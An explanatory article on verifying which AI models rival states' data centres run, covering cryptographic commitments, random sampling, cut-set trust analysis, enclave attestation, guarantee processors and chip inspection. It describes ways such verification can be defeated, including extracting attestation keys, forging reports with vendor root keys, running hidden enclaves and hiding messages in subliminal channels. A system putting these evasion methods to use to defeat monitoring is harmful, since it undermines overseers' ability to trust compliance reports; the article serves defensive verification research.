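# Verifying AI computation when each side trusts only its own hardware

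## What the verifier and the data centre's owner each need to trust

AI compute verification means checking which AI models another party's computers have run, on what data and for what purpose. Much of the research is aimed at treaties between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agree that no AI model may be deployed, even inside the company that built it, until it has passed specified tests. One of them then declares that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips served only approved models last month. The other wants evidence, but it cannot send its engineers to inspect the machines, because the machines hold customers' inputs and the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). It also has no reason to believe a log written by the owner's software on chips that the owner could have altered.

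In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya lists an approval rule of this kind among those the two countries might negotiate. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), starts from a similar rule. Most of the technology for checking such rules still exists only as proposals. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used.

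The Prover owns the hardware and makes claims about it, and the Verifier wants evidence for those claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that under some agreements every state holds both roles at once. A state that demands an intrusive check on its rival must then expect the same check at home. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all its domestic companies. The Prover wants to break the rules in secret, and the Verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data.

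### Correctness and secrecy

The Verifier needs a true verdict (correctness), and the Prover needs to know that nothing beyond the verdict gets out (secrecy). Both requirements are long established in secure multiparty computation, where parties who distrust one another compute a joint result from private inputs. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, separately require that the parties learn nothing except the output and that the output is correct.

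The Verifier's need for a correct verdict and the Prover's need to protect its secrets are separate requirements, because a design can meet either one without the other. If the Prover hands over every log and model, the Verifier can reach a correct verdict, but the Prover has no secrets left. If a sealed system reports only that the Prover is compliant, the secrets are safe, but the Verifier has no evidence that the report is true. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance seems to make a state less safe. They consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

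The two sides also differ in how much leakage they can tolerate. A Prover might try to run forbidden work and smuggle the results out of its monitored servers through some unintended path. If the Verifier can keep the data rate of that path low enough, the forbidden work becomes impractical. The Prover can tolerate much less leakage where the Verifier's programmable devices work directly on weights and customer data. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a customer, and Cankaya argues that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

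### What it means to trust a component

Security engineers use the word "trusted" differently from most people. In "What Is Security Engineering?", the opening chapter of his textbook, Ross Anderson adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. His example is an NSA employee who is seen selling key material to a foreign diplomat. Unless the NSA authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy. Calling a chip trusted therefore means that someone is harmed if it fails, and doesn't imply that it is reliable.

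The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the set of components whose failure or malicious behaviour would break a given security property. It includes hardware, firmware and software, according to the glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) stress that the TCB should be small, while the much larger rest of the system can misbehave without affecting security. For instance, a server that supplies digitally signed messages can stay outside the TCB, because the reader's signature check would expose a forgery. They note that a failure outside the TCB may still cause the system to refuse something it should have allowed, but never to allow something it should have refused, and they call such a system "fail-secure".

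Whether a component is in the TCB depends on the property being protected, so that property needs to be named each time. In a data centre, the discs that store the Prover's records are outside the TCB for correctness if the Verifier holds a reliable fingerprint of every record. Tampering with a disc then cannot make a dishonest Prover pass a check, although a broken disc can make an honest one fail. The same discs are inside the TCB for secrecy, because anyone who copies them has the data.

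Devices also differ in who trusts them. A unilaterally trusted device is one that one party relies on and the other distrusts, such as a chip that the Verifier designed and manufactured at home and then installed in the Prover's building. Cankaya holds that no state should rely on a processor it did not fabricate and assemble, even after inspecting it. A mutually trusted device is a single device that both parties rely on. Scher and Thiergart describe a large example, a mutually trusted data centre for re-running declared work that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak anything sensitive. They call such infrastructure "a tall order".

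### Commitments, challenges and recomputation

Most of the designs share a basic procedure, shown here for one customer's request. The request enters the data centre over a network link, and the model's answer leaves over the same link. A network tap, a device that copies or hashes the traffic on a link, computes a hash of the data. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from the data, but nobody can practically recover the data from it if the data is hard to guess. The Verifier receives only the hash, which is a commitment, meaning that it fixes the data at that moment without revealing it. If the Prover later edits a single character of the answer, the hash will be different.

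The Prover keeps the data and a list of claims about it, such as that a particular approved model produced a given answer to a given request. The list of approved models can itself consist of commitments. In Cankaya's scheme, developers give an independent body a commitment to every checkpoint (a saved state of a model), and the body never sees the weights.

Days or months later, the Verifier issues a challenge, in which it picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The Prover must bring the data into an evaluation environment, an isolated room or rack inside its own facility. If any of the data is missing or does not hash to the committed value, the Prover fails the challenge outright.

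Matching data establishes that the Prover did not change the record, but not that the record describes what happened. To check that, machines in the evaluation environment run the claimed model again on the same request with the same settings, which is called recomputation (or replay). If an unapproved model wrote the answer, the approved one will generally not reproduce it, though a mismatch can also have innocent causes. The environment then screens the work against the rules and releases a short verdict. This is useful to the Verifier because the Prover commits to everything before it learns which records it will have to open.

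The procedure covers only declared work, for which there are commitments to check. Checking those commitments cannot reveal a computation that was never recorded. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared work as a separate problem with two parts, accounting for the whole capacity of known data centres and finding hidden ones.

### Why a few checks can deter a cheat

Whether a few random checks are enough depends on what kind of adversary the Prover is. Cryptographers traditionally designed protocols against two kinds. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. Protection against malicious parties is possible but inefficient. Aumann and Lindell introduced a kind in between, the covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. They thought this was a realistic model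 of many business, political and diplomatic settings, where being caught would damage a party's reputation.

The guarantee includes a deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a cheating strategy would succeed with probability q, the honest parties catch the cheat with probability at least ε × q. They always catch it when ε = 1, but the definition allows cheating to succeed sometimes when ε is lower. According to Cankaya, to deter cheating, the chance of detection times the loss from exposure must exceed the expected gain. The loss therefore needs to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but more than ten times as large if it is 10%.

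The covert-adversary model suits correctness better than secrecy, and two variants of Aumann and Lindell's definition show why. In one, a party caught cheating still learns the others' private inputs. In a stronger one, it learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the difference to whether a bank robber may keep the money after being arrested. A Verifier that copies an AI model's weights is like the robber who keeps the money, because no penalty can make it forget them. But when the Verifier catches a Prover cheating, it has learned of the violation, which is what it wanted from the system.

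Deterrence has other weak points. Cankaya concedes that a state could rehearse its attacks in secret on a replica of the equipment and use only those that prove reliable, so open testing may overstate the detection rate. Exposure also has to convince others if the cheater is to face consequences. In the basic covert model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a third party such as a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model with a certificate that the honest party can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. A state that has already decided to leave the agreement openly falls outside the covert model, which assumes that cheaters want to avoid being caught.

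### How many checks

Suppose that a fraction p of the committed records breaks the rules. One record drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 300 this comes to about 95%. So if 300 checks all come back clean, the Verifier can rule out a violation rate of 1% or more at about 95% confidence, in the sense that a rate that high would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty. For a rate of 0.1% it takes 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks is 3 divided by the rate one wants to exclude. In round figures, Cankaya's values are these:

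| Records checked | Chance of catching a 0.1% rate | Chance of catching a 1% rate | Rate excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | about 100% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 100% | 0.03% |

The main attraction of sampling is that the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover roughly one request in 5.7 million.

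The ceiling is a percentage, so even a low one can allow many forbidden requests. For that fleet, 0.1% is 17 million requests a day. If the Verifier keeps up its 3,000 daily checks for a year and finds no cheating, the ceiling on a steady rate of cheating falls to about 0.00027%, which still allows some 47,000 forbidden requests a day. To have a 95% chance of catching a single forbidden request in one day's traffic, the Verifier would have to check 95% of that traffic. Sampling works well against a Prover that must cheat in bulk to gain anything, such as one that serves an unapproved model to a whole army, but it does very little against one that needs only a few hundred answers. Cankaya leaves open how much covert use would matter, and the answer surely differs from rule to rule.

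The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a bad record. If a check recognises a violation only with probability r, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − r × p)^n. At r = 0.5, the 300 checks that gave a 95% chance of detecting a 1% violation rate give about 78%, and getting back to 95% takes nearly 600. When the check is whether a model is on the approved list, r may be close to 1, since this only requires matching. It will be lower where the rule concerns the purpose of an answer, which a person or program has to judge. If the Prover has corrupted the checking device so that it passes everything, r is zero and no number of samples helps, so sampling works only if the Verifier can rely on the checker.

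### A test for whether trust has gone away

Designers of verification systems often claim that their systems work without trust in some component. Fault-tree analysis is one way to examine such claims. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its handbook on the method in 1981, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes how the agency came to value it after the Challenger accident. An analyst writes down an unwanted event and works out which component failures would cause it. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, the result is a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. For example, a room with one switch and two bulbs goes dark if the switch fails or if both bulbs fail, so the minimal cut sets are {switch} and {bulb 1, bulb 2}. A component that forms a minimal cut set by itself, like the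 switch, is a single point of failure.

There are two events to prevent, and each has its own list of the sets of components whose joint failure would cause it. Correctness fails if the Verifier accepts a false claim, and secrecy fails if anything beyond the verdict leaks. A component also counts as failed if it secretly serves the other side. Engineers usually assign failure rates to components, but rates mean little when an opponent chooses what to attack. Who controls the components in each set matters more. If the opponent controls every component in a set, the property already fails.

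The test compares the lists before and after a change of design:

- The design removes trust in a component if the component no longer stands in any set.
- It reduces trust in a component that could once break the property alone and can now do so only together with others.
- It moves trust if a component that stood in no set before now stands in one.

A single design can do all of these, and may do one for correctness and another for secrecy. The examples below leave out seals, cabling and guards because all the designs compared here need them. These still matter a great deal, since an undetected cable around the tap would be enough to defeat the guarantee of correctness.

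In the baseline case, the Verifier has only the Prover's word. Correctness then has one cut set, {Prover}, and because the Prover is the Verifier's opponent, the Verifier has no assurance. Secrecy has no cut set, because there is no check through which anything could leak.

Both sides could agree to trust one shared chip that reads the challenged records, recomputes them and reports a verdict. Secure enclaves (protected regions inside a processor) and guarantee processors (security chips that sit beside an AI chip) are attempts at such a device. With this design, the Verifier no longer depends on the Prover's honesty about the committed records, but both sides depend on the chip. It becomes a single point of failure for correctness and also for secrecy, which previously had no single point of failure. The Prover could use a hidden flaw that only it knows about to pass checks it should fail,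 while the Verifier could use such a flaw to steal the model's weights.

If the Verifier instead installs its own chip and the Prover can't control the chip's output, the design provides correctness but no secrecy. The only cut set for correctness is {Verifier's chip}. The Verifier can accept this because it built the chip, although an honest design error would still undermine correctness. {Verifier's chip} is also the only cut set for secrecy, but the Prover is trying to hide its data from the Verifier, and the chip can leak that data without any component failing.

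| Design | Cut sets for correctness | Cut sets for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's word alone | {Prover}: property absent | none |
| One shared chip | {shared chip} | {shared chip} |
| Verifier's chip, output unguarded | {Verifier's chip} | {Verifier's chip}: property absent |

To give the Prover secrecy in the last case, a design has to add a component that the Prover controls, such as a guard on the output of the Verifier's chip. The chip could then leak only if the guard also failed. But every verdict would pass through the guard on its way to the Verifier. If the guard could alter a verdict unnoticed, it would be a cut set for correctness by itself, and the Prover would control it.

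## The case for one device that both sides trust

A device that both sides trust doesn't need such a guard, because it can send its verdict directly to the Verifier. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) compare such a device to a trusted third-party inspector who could examine a country's entire AI programme but report only whether it kept the rules. They think it extremely difficult to find or create an institution that the major powers would trust in this role, so they propose giving it to hardware beside each AI chip.

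The engineering case for a single device is strong. There are no outputs to compare, no rule is needed for when two devices disagree, and there is only one set of hardware to buy. The device can also sit next to the computation and read the code and data directly. Baker and colleagues rate checks inside the AI chip as the most transparent of the six kinds they examine, because the others infer what a chip did from outside measurements or information from staff, which leaves room for error and evasion. A device that monitors all the work as it happens could in principle catch a single forbidden request, which random sampling almost never does.

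The overhead might be modest. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, roughly guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% on the cost of a data centre in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with high-level political support. They estimate that encryption, one of the heavier tasks, takes about 75 operations per byte, including protection against alteration. On an Nvidia H100, encrypting all traffic on the fast link to neighbouring chips (900 gigabytes a second) would take about 3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%. Dedicated circuits might be more efficient.

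Part of the technology is also already on sale. Many processors for cloud computing, and some AI chips, contain a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) cites private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil that use enclaves to assure customers that the company cannot see their data. If a treaty inspector's check would be nearly the same as the one a customer's phone performs when it connects to such a service, governments could build on hardware that companies already have commercial reasons to improve.

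### What a signed report from an enclave proves

The check is called remote attestation. In outline, it works like this:

1. At the factory, the vendor fuses a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to certify the attestation keys with which it signs reports. The vendor keeps a root key, which vouches for all its chips.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the hash into a special register. If M is the register's value and s the next piece of software, the new value is H(M, H(s)), where H is the hash function. Each value depends on everything loaded before it, so later software cannot erase its predecessors from the record. The final value is the measurement.
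3. The chip generates a key for encrypting memory and holds it where no software can read it. The operator's own software still manages the memory, but sees only scrambled data. It can see which parts of memory the program uses and when.
4. The Verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing that number, the measurement and the versions of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), signed with an attestation key.
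5. The Verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the vendor's root key, and compares the measurement with the value it expects from code it has read. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
6. The Prover makes the same check, and only then releases the key that decrypts its model's weights inside the enclave.

Large AI models run on several chips, so the enclave has to extend across them. An Nvidia H100 can produce its own attestation report, and the main processor can then set up an encrypted channel to the H100 and bundle that report with its own.

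The signature proves that someone holding a certified key signed a particular measurement. The Verifier needs further assumptions to conclude anything else. Assuming the chip is genuine and sound, the measured software was present at launch. Assuming the measurement also covered every setting that matters, nobody changed the software's behaviour through an unmeasured setting. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such omissions when it audited WhatsApp's design. An attacker who takes over the operating system after launch can also alter programs that were sound when the chip measured them. And because the measurement is only a hash, the Verifier can't use it to learn what the program does without being able to rebuild exactly the same program from source code.

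Even a perfect report covers only one enclave, so the operator can run a different model in a second, isolated enclave on the same machine. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the reports miss 1% of that capacity, the hidden work runs at 10^17 operations a second and reaches 10^24 operations, a threshold for training runs in a draft treaty from MIRI, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Attestation therefore has to account for all of the chip's time, which commercial enclaves are not designed to do.

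The root key is a harder problem for rivals. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce a valid report of any measurement without owning a chip. Gloria Z names AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies, as the holders of these root keys. If the United States could compel one of them to help, it could forge reports. As the Prover, it could use them to defeat correctness. If China were the Prover, the United States could use a forged report to persuade China to release model weights into a fake enclave, which would defeat secrecy. By the cut-set test, the processor, the vendor's root key and the checking program are each a single point of failure for both properties.

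### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is an attempt to build a better device for this purpose. It has two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors an AI chip and checks that it follows the rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne want the two parts to work separately, partly so that different parties can design and make them.

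In the version they consider more robust, the guarantee processor has direct access to an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, so it can treat the chip as a black box. Much of the trust needed for correctness would then move from the AI chip to the guarantee processor and the enclosure. This would simplify the trusted computing base, because a leading AI chip is about as complex as anything people manufacture, while a guarantee processor can be small, comparatively slow, and open to inspection without exposing the chip maker's trade secrets. One practical place for the interlock is the network card, which already sits between a server and the rest of the cluster and which large operators sometimes replace with their own.

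One chip's work reveals little by itself because almost all AI computation looks like matrix multiplication, so the guarantee processors have to cooperate. Before a job begins, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a session key, encrypts it with the public keys of its declared partners and sends it to them. Chips outside the declared group cannot read the traffic. The processors can then add up their records and sign a claim about the whole job, for example that a training run used fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the actual number.

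To save time, each device uses one session key for all its partners. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who compromises one device could then read data from every device that had shared a key with it, or forge messages from those devices. Occasionally signing messages with a private key would make forgery harder, but would not protect data the attacker had already read.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that a later inspection would reveal an intrusion, or tamper-responsive, so that it detects an intrusion and wipes the secret keys or permanently disables the AI chip. A tamper-responsive enclosure relies on sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in its walls whose electrical properties change when cut. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verifying past work, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. A promise about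 future work needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a state that no longer minds being caught could break a tamper-evident one and carry on.

The enclosure is hard to cool because one AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, and the cooling air or liquid has to either pass through the enclosure or stop at its wall. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but someone will need to open it more often for repairs, and one successful break-in exposes every chip inside.

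The complete system is only a proposal, although there is a prototype that monitors a chip's power use. Petrie and Aarne say the devices should be ready for large-scale installation by 2027. But they roughly estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI, counting from when a chip maker starts serious work. Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker, but those devices would be easier to detach.

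### Where the shared trust sits in other designs

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to approximate what they call verifiable confidential computing, in which nobody else can tell what the Prover computed but the Prover can later prove that it followed the rules. One uses the enclaves in existing AI chips to commit to the code and data of each job. The other puts new hardware in the network to commit to the traffic between machines. In both, the Prover later sends the committed data to a neutral data centre that the two sides have built and inspected together. Enclaves there run the Verifier's secret tests on the Prover's secret data, release the result and delete the data.

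The parties could use the enclave and network methods together. A Prover that wanted to falsify the record would then have to defeat both, so the parties would need to trust each one less. But both methods end in the same neutral data centre, which remains a single point of failure for correctness and secrecy. Harack and colleagues suggest using several such centres in different jurisdictions. A second centre could repeat a disputed test, which helps with correctness, but it would also be another place from which the weights could leak.

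Baker and colleagues put the device inside the AI chip. Their on-chip layer starts from secure boot, a feature that restricts a chip to approved system software. That software would make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which model produced which output from which input. The chip has to keep the approved software running all the time, because otherwise it could run a second job without reporting it. One of their ideas is a counter that nobody can turn back and that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without that software. In a stricter variant, the chip would refuse to run forbidden work. The vendor normally decides which software is approved, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to the Verifier.

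Secure boot and enclaves are already common enough for trials. The UK's AI Security Institute used existing enclaves to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues conclude that current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough for rival states. The same chip has to run the AI model and monitor it, so any improvement in security may slow the chip or delay its sale. A flaw in the circuitry could mean replacing millions of expensive chips, because it usually cannot be repaired after manufacture.

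### How two rivals might come to trust the same chip

The obvious first step is to publish the guarantee processor's design. If its circuits and software are open, experts on both sides, and anyone else, can search them for backdoors. Harack and colleagues suggest offering large bounties for flaws, which they think could attract scrutiny that even the great powers would struggle to match. Simplicity also helps. Linux has millions of lines of code, but Baker and colleagues point to open programs for isolating virtual machines that expose only tens of thousands of lines to attack. Some open chip designs have reached the market. Gloria Z cites projects including OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and products including Chromebook laptops.

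A factory could add something to a chip that isn't in its open design, and the altered chip may look and behave like the others from the outside. Engineers call such a malicious addition or change a hardware trojan. Baker and colleagues note that most research on trojans assumes an honest designer and a dishonest manufacturer. Between rival states, the designer may be dishonest too. The Verifier must then establish that the design has no backdoor, that the chip matches the design, and that the inspected security circuit controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

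The two sides could make the chip together, with each side's engineers watching production. Harack and colleagues think this is unlikely to be politically feasible at the most advanced factories unless someone finds a way to protect the trade secrets there, which chip companies and their governments guard closely. Older factories are a better prospect, and a device that only checks or hashes data does not need the newest technology. Joint production would also help with the root key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that others can compare the lists. A forged key would have to appear in all of them to go unnoticed, which reduces the need to trust the vendor without shifting all of that trust to another party.

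A laboratory can inspect a finished chip, but doing so destroys it. The laboratory strips the chip one layer at a time, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, reconstructs the circuit and compares it with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, the laboratory could strip many copies in parallel and stop at a different depth in each, but it would need more chips and equipment. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect a leading chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that two such chips are identical. Simple chips with large features are easier to image.

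Both sides must therefore inspect a random sample and infer something about the chips that survive. If a batch contains N chips, of which k are altered, and the inspectors destroy m of them at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

P(find) = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a batch of 10,000 and destroy 300. If 100 of the chips carry a trojan, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one chip does, their chance is 3%. Harack and colleagues draw the same distinction in words: random inspection limits a cheat who must alter hardware widely, but offers no practical protection where a single altered chip can open the whole system.

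Random selection works much better if the parties need only a few devices. Suppose they need one checker for an evaluation environment. They make 100 copies, pick one at random to install, and have inspectors take apart the other 99. If a saboteur altered one copy, there is a 1% chance that the parties install it, and otherwise the inspectors would find it. If the saboteur altered two or more, the inspectors would certainly get at least one of them. This is a good reason to make the trusted device small and to use few of them, but random selection gives less assurance when every AI chip in a data centre needs a FlexHEG.

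As with sampled records, the figures hold only if inspectors recognise a trojan when they see one. They may not, because a transistor's behaviour depends partly on traces of other elements in the silicon, known as dopants. A manufacturer can change how a transistor works by altering only the dopants, and a comparison of the wiring would miss the change. More elaborate imaging may catch some of these changes. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stripping selected regions of the chip can expose even trojans that use analogue effects.

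Custody of the device is also a problem, one that arose first in nuclear arms control. Inspectors who want to confirm that an object is a warhead can measure its radiation, but a full measurement would reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement but shows only a pass or a fail. American laboratories built prototypes called CIVET and TRIS. The warhead's owner worries that the device records more than it displays, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show a pass. If either party takes the device away to examine it alone, the other can no longer be sure that it hasn't been altered.

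Harack and colleagues see the same problem with verification chips and argue that taking turns cannot solve it, whichever side goes first. They propose a joint facility where engineers from both sides test the hardware at the same time. They are somewhat encouraged by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States used new equipment to check that missiles leaving a Soviet plant complied. Development of that equipment had begun years before the signing.

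### What attackers have managed

Commercial enclaves have a poor record against people with physical access, largely because they weren't designed to stop them. Gloria Z explains that designers originally aimed to stop software attacks, such as those by an administrator who controls the operating system. They relied on locks and cameras to deter anyone who might open the machine. In a treaty, the Prover owns the building, the locks and the machine, so these measures can't be relied on to deter it.

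In one kind of physical attack, the attacker puts a small device on the wires between a processor and its memory. The data on those wires is encrypted, but in predictable patterns, and an attacker who can record or manipulate the traffic may eventually recover secret keys. A Prover that extracts the attestation key from its own chip can sign any report in that chip's name. Gloria Z calls this key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting. Researchers published several physical attacks on commercial enclaves in 2025.

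Software can also extract secrets indirectly. The Spectre and Foreshadow attacks exploited the way processors guess what work will come next, and let other programs read protected memory. Plundervolt lowered the processor's voltage to cause errors that leaked keys. Vendors have patched many flaws of this type, and a long list of known flaws partly shows that people are looking for them. Still, Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's enclave and root-of-trust technologies. They also report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification.

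Vendors claim little more than this record supports. According to Nvidia's documentation for its Hopper chips, which Harack and colleagues cite, the chips' enclave feature is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a product that protects a bank's data from a cloud provider, but it rules out relying on the product alone when the attacker is a state that has the chip.

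Purpose-built enclosures have done better. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. The makers say little about how the protection works. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate how much each additional break-in would cost.

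### Whether fear of exposure is enough

Defenders of the single device can answer that each additional break-in makes cheating harder and riskier. A Prover that fears exposure has to defeat many enclosures without leaving a trace on any of them, and keep the secret through every later inspection. In the 10,000-chip example, the hidden training run needed the full capacity of 100 chips. If opening each enclosure has an independent 1% chance of alerting the Verifier, opening 100 gives a 63% chance of exposure. At 5% per enclosure, the chance of exposure is above 99%. So a seal that an expert can usually defeat might still deter a state that would have to defeat 100 of them.

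Other evidence would raise the odds further. Harack and colleagues propose video cameras, acoustic and power sensors, and cryptographic messages that each device must answer every few seconds, leaving little time to take the device apart. But AI chips often fail for innocent reasons, so a missed reply is weak evidence of cheating. Detailed readings of a chip's power use, taken a thousand times a second, can also reveal data, even when the chip is running an enclave. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which depends on the device. Even an enclave that a determined laboratory can break might then be useful as one source of evidence among several.

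The reply is persuasive against large-scale physical tampering, but less so against a flaw in the shared design. A Prover that finds a flaw in the guarantee processor's software may be able to exploit it on every device without opening any enclosure, so targeting more devices would no longer multiply the chances of exposure. The best protection is the small, open design, which makes such a flaw less likely but cannot rule it out.

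The reply hardly works for secrecy, since a thief needs to open only one device and exposing the theft cannot undo it. The Prover would have to trust the shared device on every machine that handles its model, and trust that no hostile engineer worked on any of those devices.

Some of the idea's supporters hedge against this dependence. One option Petrie and Aarne list is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. Baker and colleagues favour separating the verification hardware from the AI chip, so that each can specialise. If the Verifier operates that hardware itself, it can buy from suppliers it already trusts and avoid much of the work of inspecting a rival's chips.

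## How one side's device can work under the other side's watch

A Verifier that runs its own monitoring hardware can rely on the results, but the Prover then has a rival's device reading its traffic. Some designers think the Prover can accept this without trusting the device, as long as the Prover can see everything the device sends and stop anything it didn't agree to. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the network tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They cite a survey that found no single safeguard in chip design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent, so their design uses no processor that both sides must trust. Cryptographers had worked on the same problem decades earlier, first for nuclear treaties and then for electronic money.

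### Sensors on a rival's territory

Gustavus Simmons studied treaty monitoring at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. To check a ban on nuclear tests, one state (the monitor) places sensors such as seismometers on the territory of another (the host). The monitor needs to know that the readings come from its sensors, since the host could otherwise replace the readings from an explosion with readings from a quiet day. The host needs to know that the sensors send nothing except the agreed readings. The monitor corresponds to the Verifier and the host to the Prover.

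*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a scheme in which the sensor adds a fixed pattern to each reading and encrypts the two together with a secret key. In the paper's example, the reading is 48 bits long and the pattern is 16 zeros, so a forger's made-up message has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros. The host gets a different key, which can decrypt messages but not create them. The host decrypts each message and checks that it contains only the expected reading before forwarding it.

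If the same key both encrypted and decrypted messages, the host could use it to forge readings. The monitor would therefore hand over the key only after each message had gone out, too late for the host to stop any leak it found.

Simmons found that a sensor could pass the host's inspection and still send a hidden message. Suppose the sensor has two secret encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts the output of either one to the same reading. The sensor uses the first key to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The host sees a correct reading either way. The monitor, which knows both keys, encrypts the reading with each, sees which result matches the sensor's message, and learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. It weakens the protection against forgery, because twice as many encrypted messages are valid and a random forgery succeeds one time in 32,768.

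Digital signatures offer much more room. In the ElGamal scheme, the public values are a large prime p, a base w and a key k = w^u mod p, where u is the signer's secret. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r that shares no factor with p − 1, computes x = w^r mod p, and finds the y for which

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can confirm that k^x · x^y equals w^m modulo p. But this test says nothing about how the signer chose r. A dishonest sensor can use a hidden message m* as r, and a monitor that knows u can recover it:

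m* = y⁻¹(m − ux) (mod p − 1).

The hidden message can be as long as the signed one. The monitor would have no trouble learning u, since it built the sensor.

A hidden message of only a few bits may be enough to do harm. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so a short message hidden in each signature could have revealed which ones held missiles. The historical details are less certain than the mathematics. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the NSA thought the attack would be easy to prevent in practice, and that a reader who seemed to know the missiles of the period doubted Simmons's account of the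 background.

Simmons later claimed a complete technical solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The solution chains several authentication channels, one from each party, so that each party needs to trust only its own. The parties could forge data undetectably only if all of them colluded. But Simmons assumed that a working sensor system already existed and that any deception would consist of manipulating its data.

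### Wallets with observers

*Wallet Databases with Observers* (Chaum and Pedersen, 1993) deals with a similar conflict between a bank and its customers. It starts with two kinds of computer people might use for everyday payments. A smart card protects the bank because the customer cannot modify or probe it, but for the same reason the customer cannot tell what information it reveals. A personal computer protects the customer, who controls everything inside it, but the bank cannot rely on it.

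In one design for electronic cash, the bank issues a tamper-proof chip, called the observer, that sits inside a computer the customer controls, called the wallet. The observer can communicate with the outside world only through the wallet. The bank relies on the observer to stop the customer from spending the same coin twice, and the customer relies on the wallet to stop the observer from reporting the purchases.

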